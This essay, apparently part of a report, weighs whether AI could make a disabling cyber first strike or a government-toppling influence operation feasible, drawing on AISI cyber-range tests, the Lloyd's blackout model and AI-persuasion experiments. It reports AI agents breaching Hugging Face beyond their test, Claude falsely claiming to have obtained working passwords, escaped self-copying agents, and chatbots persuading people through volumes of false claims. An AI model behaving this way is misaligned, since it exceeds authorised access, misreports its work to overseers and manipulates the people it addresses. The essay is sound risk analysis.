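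This record is a reason for scepticism, but it may understate what states can do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks as small and reversible, and that Russia preferred conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine. But a government has good reason to save its most damaging attacks for a major war, because using one lets every potential victim repair the flaw it exploited. In 2016 The New York Times reported that the United States had prepared a plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed. Diplomacy produced an agreement in 2015, so it is unknown whether the plan would have worked.

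### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that these disappointing results have a common cause. Hackers work by secretly exploiting a system that somebody else designed and can change at any time. He claims that this forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control. *Speed* is how soon an operation takes effect. *Intensity* covers both how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it hits. *Control* is how far the attackers can determine what happens, both in the system they have entered and beyond it.

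Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attacking more targets requires entering more networks, which gives more people a chance to notice. Suppose each victim has a 2 per cent chance of detecting the intrusion and warning the others. With 10 victims, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent. With 50, it is 64 per cent. Attackers can reduce the risk by moving more carefully, but then the operation takes longer.

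The 2016 grid attack mostly fits this theory, because it was more ambitious than the previous year's attack, took longer and went wrong. After its first blackout, Sandworm spent another year developing software that could, in principle, have caused lasting damage to equipment. But the hackers had misunderstood how the control system handled network addresses, so some of their commands never reached their targets. Engineers had also learned from the previous year and restored power in 75 minutes.

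However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 operation as more intense than the first because of what it might have done, although it achieved less. He also says it took 31 months, but he counts from May 2014, before the first attack. Counted from the first blackout, it took 12 months, compared with 19 for the first operation. And the mistake with the addresses was a programming error that a better test might have caught, so it is a poor basis for a general law.

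NotPetya is stronger evidence. Sandworm prepared it in six months, less than a third of the time it had needed for the first blackout, and hit far more computers. But the hackers lost control of it, and it reached organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. In October 2017, Sandworm reused much of the code in an attack called BadRabbit, but limited how the program spread. That operation took about a year and hit only around 200 targets.

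Still, a government that expected to be at war within hours might not care about sanctions or damage to bystanders. Its attack could combine speed and intensity, as NotPetya did, if it gave up control. The trade-off then limits what the attack can be used for, rather than how much harm it does. A program that spreads unpredictably can ruin thousands of companies, but the attacker cannot count on it to reach a particular radar station at a particular minute.

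Discovery is also less likely to stop an operation than the theory suggests. All the Ukrainian companies that lost power in 2015 had found signs of the intrusion months earlier, but none acted on them.

Maschmeyer's main case study covers only five operations, all in one conflict, and later events complicate it. The security company Mandiant reported that Sandworm cut power in part of Ukraine in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. Mandiant thought the group might have developed the part of the attack aimed at the control system in as little as two months. Practice can evidently make hackers faster, although this blackout was also small and brief compared with the damage from the missiles.

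In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and more urgent. If he is right, the trade-off between speed, intensity and control matters most to a state attempting a disarming cyber strike. That state would need all three, because it would have to finish before its lead ran out, hit nearly everything that mattered and know in advance that the attack would work.

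### A blackout across fifteen states

No known cyberattack has caused a national catastrophe, so estimates of the worst case come from models. The best-known estimate is in *Business Blackout* (2015), which Lloyd's, the London insurance market, produced with the University of Cambridge to assess the claims insurers might face after an attack on the American power grid.

In the scenario, hired hackers spend months getting into more than 100 control rooms in the north-eastern United States. Protective devices stop them in 57 per cent of the control rooms, but they still gain access to more than 70 generators. One day in July they wreck 50 of the generators. The sudden loss of supply makes the grid unstable, and undamaged power stations disconnect to avoid damage. The blackout covers fifteen states and Washington, DC, and leaves 93 million people without electricity. Pumps, traffic lights, ports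 and card payments stop working. Elderly people die of heat, and a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill.

Lloyd's modelled three versions. The third column below adds up the partial outages and expresses them as days of total blackout across the region.

| Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% of power is back | Equivalent days of total blackout | Direct losses | Lost GDP over five years |
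|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 50 | 3 | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The direct losses are about $16 billion per day of blackout in all three versions. The five-year totals are at least four times the direct losses because they include the wider effects on the economy, and they depend on much rougher assumptions. Lloyd's assumes that consumption and workers' productivity halve wherever the power is off. In the mildest version, 29.5 per cent of the population loses power for 3.78 of the 91 days in a quarter, so national consumption falls by 0.295 × (3.78 ÷ 91) × 0.5, or 0.61 per cent. The model then adds a fall in market confidence of 5, 10 or 20 per cent, depending on the version. There has been no comparable event to check those numbers against.

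Even the trillion-dollar figure is about 1 per cent of what the American economy would normally produce in five years. In the model, output returns to normal before the end of the third year.

Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and says it is not a prediction, but places the attack within the range of events that insurers must be able to survive, which extends to those expected once in 200 years. An event with a 1-in-200 chance each year has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in a decade. This benchmark is meant for insurers in ordinary times and is of little use for estimating the risk during a war with a major power, when an enemy would have much stronger reasons to attempt such an attack.

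The least convincing part of the scenario is how long the blackout lasts. The region has 676 large generators, so wrecking 50 leaves 93 per cent intact. In August 2003 a cascading failure cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, and most had it back within two days. If the attack caused the equivalent of only one day of total blackout, direct losses at Lloyd's rate would be $16 billion instead of $61 billion.

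Lloyd's says the delay happens because companies are afraid to reconnect the remaining generators until they know what destroyed the others. Something similar happened in May 2021, when criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about six days. A power company would be under much more pressure to reconnect, because hospitals and water systems would be failing.

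To keep half the region without power for weeks through damage alone, the attackers would have to wreck about half of the 676 generators, and more if the region had spare capacity. They could instead strike again as the power returned, which would give the operators a good reason to stay offline. But their hidden access would have to survive while every available security team was looking for it. AI could make both approaches more feasible by studying many plants at once, so Lloyd's longer outages are more plausible for an attacker with a large AI lead than for the scenario's small team of hired hackers.

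### Costly attacks and disabling attacks

A cyberattack can cost a country hundreds of billions of dollars while leaving its ability to retaliate almost untouched. An attacker that blacks out half the cities it targeted still does about half the economic damage it intended, but an attack meant to disarm an enemy fails completely if it misses half the missiles, because the enemy can retaliate with those.

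The two kinds of damage also differ in timescale. Most of the losses in the Lloyd's model build up over months and years, as orders go unfilled and investors lose confidence, but a government needs only minutes or hours to order a retaliatory strike. During that time its armed forces can run on their own generators and fuel, as hospitals do in the scenario. Nuclear command and control has additional protection, and a missile submarine at sea does not depend on the civilian grid.

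A "splendid first cyber strike" would have to stop the victim from retaliating by cyberattack, and even that would be difficult. A few dozen skilled people with laptops, a generator and a satellite link could still attack, and some of them might already be abroad. The victim may also have planted software in the attacker's networks years earlier, as the United States accuses China of doing in American networks. The attacker would have to find all of that software beforehand, in its hospitals, ports and power stations as well as its military systems.

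Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option*, similarly distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government's decisions, wearing down its strength and overthrowing it. He argues that cyber operations can only wear an opponent down. That fits what happened after NotPetya, when Ukraine lost half a per cent of its GDP but continued to move closer to the European Union. In 2022, under invasion, its economy shrank by nearly 30 per cent, but it kept fighting.

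A brief disruption could still matter a great deal if another weapon exploited it. If a cyberattack blinded a country's air defences for 20 minutes, bombers could do permanent damage in that time. The Nitro Zeus plan reportedly targeted air defences, communications and electricity together, which suggests that American planners were considering something similar. The attacker would need much tighter control than Sandworm had over NotPetya, because its pilots would be relying on the radars failing at the right minute.

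## Does AI make a disabling cyberattack feasible?

AI has made it much cheaper to break into computer networks, but nobody has publicly shown that it can disable a whole country's computers at once. The argument that it could do so starts from a shortage of skilled people. Sandworm spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks before it caused the 2015 blackout, and probably no state has enough experts to do that at a thousand power stations. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that this shortage is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. If he is right, an attacker with enough AI could study many targets at the same time, which would reduce the trade-off between the speed of an attack and the number of targets it hits.

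### What the 2026 tests measured

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

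In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit.

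AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The new Mythos was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

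AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems, a special workstation for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in the earlier ranges, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. To succeed, a model had to obtain a scrambled password that would give it control of the research computers.

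| Range | What it imitates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
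| Zero Energy | Better defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Better defended company | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Better defended company | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to say much about the improvement in Mythos. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

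They also surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models tested ideas about how the network worked and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

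AISI also measures progress with shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a single program. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Mythos then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure how good such models are.

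### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing missing from these ranges is people trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no security team watches the network or responds to incidents.

A longer attack gives a security team more time to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that the team has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the intruder each hour. An attack would then go unnoticed about 1 per cent of the time if it lasted 42.6 hours, 20 per cent if it lasted 15.4 hours, and 57 per cent if it lasted 5.3 hours. The faster model would therefore be far more dangerous to a defended network, although both models succeeded in every attempt against an undefended one.

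Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup mistake by AISI's engineers also helped the models by giving them access to internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but provides little evidence of whether they can get in. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

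AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, whereas the public versions usually refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards matter less for states than for criminals, because a government that controls the developer or steals the model can use it without them.

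Tests on these ranges may understate the danger in some ways. AISI says models could do better with improved supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance. Real networks are also often less secure than Zero Energy, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* points out. They contain forgotten machines, old software and employees who open malicious attachments.

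OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. The framework's 2025 version reserved that level for models that could exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI believes its results support the rating.

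Results are more mixed in tests on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, describes attacks on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 30 per cent of the medium ones, up from 15 per cent. Models may also do well on some tests because they read about the flaws during training. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that draws on OpenAI's figures, Astra's score on one benchmark fell from 100 to 39 per cent when the test no longer included historical flaws. Even at 39 per cent, a state would have many working attacks if it could run the model against thousands of programs.

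None of these tests comes close to measuring sabotage on a national scale. The most relevant is Cooling Tower, which a model passes by completing seven steps in one simulated plant. A saboteur would have to master a different layout at each of a hundred real power stations without alerting the others.

### What real intrusions have shown

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers got into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By its account, people had to step in at only a few important decisions in each operation, so a small team could run many at once.

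The campaign stole information and did not damage anything, so it is weak evidence about sabotage. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Such errors would be a much bigger problem for a general who has to know that every enemy radar will fail at dawn than for a spy, who can check claims later and discard the false ones.

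The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was larger and had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the incident, found that about 700 agents took part. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents gained access to the company's production database, which holds the data its live services use.

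This shows that many agents can attack a real company together, and get deep into its systems, without anybody directing them. But Hugging Face detected the intruders almost at once, with the help of its own AI agents, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. A state preparing a secret strike needs to stay hidden for weeks or months, and having hundreds of active agents may make that harder. Hugging Face is also an internet company, whose systems use the kind of software that models know best.

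A more recent attack did cause disruption. On 27 November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced problems with some of its online services, and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused them. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although the investigation was still under way and the government had not named the attackers. The department continued to pay benefits and pensions as normal, so if early accounts are right, the attack was damaging but left the department's most important function working.

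### How the same AI helps both sides

Whether AI favours attackers depends on how much it speeds up each step in exploiting and fixing a software flaw. Someone has to find the flaw. An attacker then has to turn it into a working attack, which the defender may detect. The software's maker has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. AI can speed up all of these steps, but by very different amounts.

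AI can help attackers and defenders about equally with finding flaws, because both can use the same model to search the same program. The program's maker has an advantage, since it has the original code and can search before release. After finding a flaw, an attacker must still work out how to exploit it. The Astra models' skill at building their own tools suggests that AI is making this step much quicker too.

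Defenders can watch their own networks, which attackers cannot easily do. AI can read activity logs that no human team would have time to read, as it did at Hugging Face. But organisations' existing tools may not detect an AI intruder. When AISI let models search a copy of its own systems for weaknesses, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

Repairs are slower than attacks partly because they have to be reliable. An attack that fails on one computer in ten can still be very useful, but no hospital would accept an update that crashed that many. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. AI can write a repair in minutes, but a careful organisation will still want to test it before installing it everywhere.

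Installing repairs is usually the slowest step in fixing a flaw, and speeding it up can help defenders more than faster hacking helps attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service helped cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If an attacker needs one day to exploit a newly discovered flaw, this reduces the time the government's computers are exposed from 49 days to seven. If AI let the attacker work instantly, each of those figures would rise by only one day.

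But eight days is still a long time in a war. An attacker who has prepared attacks on many unknown flaws can use them all in one morning, before anyone has started writing patches. Installing patches faster limits how often the attacker can strike again, but it does not prevent the initial damage.

### Old equipment and early access

Industrial equipment takes much longer to repair than office computers. Power stations and water works often use controllers that are decades old. Many of these were never meant to be on the internet, and some were made by companies that no longer exist. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* quotes a security executive who says older systems may be hard to update or unable to run modern protections.

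Even when a patch is available, the operator may have to stop the machinery to install it. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a patch released at a random time will wait six months on average, however quickly AI wrote it. That is about as long as American models have recently led Chinese ones. A state with a better model could therefore find flaws in an enemy's power stations, and most of them could still be unpatched when its lead ended.

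Operators can reduce this danger without modifying the old machines, by disconnecting them or putting a modern computer in front of them to block suspicious commands. They have to be careful about letting AI do the blocking, because it could wrongly shut a valve. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that a wrong defensive action in an industrial system can be as disruptive as an attack.

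A new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so whoever gets it first can exploit them before the other side can respond. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws and an attacker's AI finds 900 of them. If the defenders' AI independently finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defenders repair them all, the attacker is left with about 90. If the defenders have an older model that finds only half, the attacker is left with about 450. When both sides use the same model, it will probably find many of the same flaws for each, so the attacker may be left with fewer than 90.

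When Anthropic announced Mythos, it tried to give defenders this advantage through Project Glasswing. According to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, the project was meant to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on the flaws Mythos could find. The British government has since used advanced models to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

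But a government could also use its early access to collect flaws and keep them secret. It could deny access to other countries too, including friendly ones. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished with them. Britain later regained access.

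Such an advantage may not last long, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. A British official quoted by Help Net Security expects open models to match Astra during 2027. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the gap is wider on the simulated networks than on short puzzles, and the networks are a better guide to a real attack. A few months could be enough to prepare a strike, but probably not to wait for a good moment to launch it.

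### Would defenders win in the long run?

There is a good argument that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects it to create short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. A company that searches its code with the best available model before releasing it can remove most of the flaws that an equally good model would find later. It also has to repair each flaw only once and can send the repair to every customer, so the attacker has to find a new flaw each time.

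This argument assumes that defenders will have models as good as the attackers' and will install what those models produce. It also deals only with faulty software, and even perfect code would not stop an employee from giving away a password. ITPro reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts.

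Lohn concludes that cyber conflict is too varied to say whether attack or defence has the advantage overall. His study collected nine arguments for each side, some of which seem to contradict each other. For example, one argument for attack is that attackers need to succeed only once, while one for defence is that attackers must get through every defence. He also identifies 44 ways in which AI might change cyber conflict.

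An attacker can be almost certain to get into a network and still be unlikely to reach its target. If a company has 1,000 computers on the internet, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of having a usable flaw, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one way in. If it must then get past ten internal barriers, with a 90 per cent chance at each, its chance of reaching the target is only 35 per cent. AI that raised the chance at each barrier to 99 per cent would raise the total to 90 per cent. Better AI would therefore make the most difference to long, complicated attacks, which sabotage requires.

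Burdette and colleagues at RAND describe four contests in future warfare, one of which is cyber attack against cyber defence. According to a summary by MIT's Security Studies Program, they advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for "cyber resilience", meaning the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. This is sensible whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because a force that can keep operating after losing half its computers does not have to fix every flaw before an attacker exploits it.

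An eventual advantage in defence does little to reassure a government worried about a surprise attack, because a state with a large AI lead would attack while defenders were still catching up. The prospect of better defences might even encourage that state to act sooner, since the software flaws it had collected would become less useful every month.

### Dubber and Lazar's case for catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in cyberspace without being superintelligent. They are concerned with fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They found existing AI tools that could do, or nearly do, the first six of the seven stages in a standard model of a cyberattack. The exception was the last stage, in which the attacker carries out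 its mission.

In 2025, they considered autonomous decision-making at that stage the weakest link. Zero Energy has since strengthened their argument, because the Astra models pursued a goal for many hours in a complicated network without help. But the goal was narrow, and obtaining a password is much simpler than deciding how and when to cut off a country's water.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening essential services is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. They also think states will want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate if the government were destroyed or cut off from the internet. Such a system would appeal especially to countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They fear that these pressures will lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

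An AI agent that escaped its owner's control could be much more dangerous than a runaway drone, because it could copy itself to new machines, whereas a drone stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition. Hidden copies could keep attacking as engineers reconnected a grid, which would make the weeks-long blackouts in the Lloyd's scenario more plausible.

The most capable models, however, need expensive specialised chips, so an escaped agent could not run a full copy of itself on an ordinary office computer. It would have to use data centres, where the owners might notice the load and turn off the power, or rely on smaller, less capable models. These limits will shrink as small models improve, but for now they make an escaped agent easier to contain than a simple self-copying program like NotPetya.

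The harm Dubber and Lazar have in mind is also far greater than any recorded cyberattack has caused. They take their definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the range. A cyberattack could kill that many only if essential services failed across a large area for a long time and emergency supplies failed too. Dubber and Lazar make a good case that this is possible and that states have reasons to build the tools for it, but they do not show how likely it is.

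### Judging the splendid first cyber strike

A "splendid first cyber strike" requires precision that causing a catastrophe does not. The weapon Mitre imagines must leave the victim unable to retaliate by cyberattack, and it must meet the same five conditions as any other wonder weapon.

An attacker could probably develop most of the parts of a disabling cyberattack. The 2026 tests suggest that AI can already find new software flaws and move through company networks, and that it is improving quickly. Military and industrial systems are harder to attack, because many have no outside connection and outsiders know little about how they work. An attacker can still reach some isolated systems through infected equipment or a recruited insider, but AI speeds up those methods less.

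Time would also be less of a problem than for physical weapons, because the attacker could run as many copies of its AI agents as its chips allow. The attacker would still have to get into each network and stay hidden until the day of the attack, and the risk of discovery would rise with each one it entered.

It is much harder to see how a careful government could trust such a weapon. The government could practise on copies of the enemy's networks, which is an advantage over a nuclear first strike. But the copies would be only as accurate as its information about the real networks. AISI designed Zero Energy itself, with expert help, and still overlooked an error in one router. An attacker reproducing thousands of foreign networks would make many more such errors, and some would spoil its plan.

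The attacker also could not know whether it had found every system. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed by doing it twice. If two independent searches each find 80 enemy systems, and 64 of them are the same, there are probably about 100 in total, of which four remain undiscovered. The method fails if the enemy has deliberately hidden some systems. No search of a network will find a spare computer that is switched off in a warehouse, or backup copies of software on a disk in a safe.

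In a disarming strike, the attacker has to succeed everywhere, because a single surviving team could retaliate, whereas a thief or a spy needs only one success.

The same AI that might make a splendid first cyber strike possible also makes that surviving team more dangerous. If attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy continue to cost $168, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. The victim could keep models and attack tools on computers in several countries, and if open models do match Astra in 2027, it would not need to develop its own. A cyber dead hand could retaliate automatically, without a surviving team.

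A country that suspected a disabling cyberattack was coming could disconnect important systems, replace passwords, return some equipment to manual control and practise working without computers. These measures are expensive and inconvenient, so governments may put them off, but none of them requires AI as good as the attacker's. Like a nuclear strike, a cyberattack is much more likely to succeed against a country that isn't expecting it.

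Even a completely successful cyberattack would leave the victim with its other weapons. A state that had lost all its hackers and servers could still fire missiles at the attacker's power stations and data centres, and a nuclear power could threaten the attacker's cities. The cyberattack would therefore be most useful alongside a military attack, or against a country with few other ways to retaliate. Using it against a nuclear power would be extremely risky, because a government whose computer systems had just failed might conclude that its missiles were the next target.

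## Could AI-run influence operations disable a rival government?

A state with a large AI lead could try to influence the people who control its rival's weapons and computers instead of attacking the systems themselves. To disable a government this way, AI would have to persuade individuals, the state would have to reach enough of them, and their new opinions would have to change what the government did. Researchers have tested persuasion in some very large experiments, but they know much less about reach and almost nothing about whether such an operation could stop a government from functioning.

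### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. On average, the conversation moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start 26.5 points. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

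AI chatbots moved voters less in an American presidential election than in Canadian and Polish campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that David Rand of Cornell University and his colleagues ran during all three. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

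Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the same team found its largest shift in opinion among 500 people discussing a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, and that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, but few had thought much about psychedelics. A hostile state would often have a harder task, because it would want to change strongly held views on questions such as whether a country should defend itself.

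*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Its 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the political issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

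| Persuader | Average shift towards the assigned view, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

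No individual debater, canvasser or online worker did convincingly better than the AI. Among participants who opposed the assigned view at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

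These effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

If the changes in opinion had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month of the 2025 experiment, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. A small part of the change therefore seems to last much longer than the rest, although the two experiments used different models and issues. A state that wanted the full effect would have to hold its conversations just before a vote or decision, or keep repeating them. Hackenburg and his colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

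### Would a better AI be much more persuasive?

Chatbots have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

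Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So there is little evidence so far that an AI could control people by learning their personal weaknesses. But the models in these studies had only participants' survey answers, while a state might have years of a person's private messages.

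The 2026 experiment tested the importance of information directly. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it went from making about 37 factual claims per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiment, about 30 per cent of the claims made in the most persuasive set-ups were wrong, compared with 16 per cent on average. Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate. But telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. A propagandist therefore seems to benefit from making more claims than a listener can check, but to gain little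 from making them false on purpose.

This is evidence against the idea that a large AI lead would bring a large lead in persuasion. The 2025 experiment suggests that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would move people only about 1.6 points further, and one with a hundred times as much about 3.2 points further. Extra training in persuasion raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model of the time. A state well behind in AI could therefore have a chatbot nearly as persuasive as the leader's.

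Reading speed may also set a limit. Most people need more than a minute to read 294 words, so a model that wrote even faster would not help. A superintelligence might find something much more effective than presenting many facts, but the experiments give no indication of what that would be.

### What paid volunteers cannot show

Participants in the 2026 experiment earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in each political conversation. Outside an experiment, most people would not spend that long arguing about housing policy with a stranger. In the 2025 experiment, participants could leave after two exchanges with full pay but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they start. However, they had all volunteered for a study, and nobody was arguing the other side.

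The American voters also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A secret operation might do better because its targets would be less wary, or worse because they would have no reason to start talking to the AI. A change in a participant's rating also may not change their vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale will probably still vote the same way.

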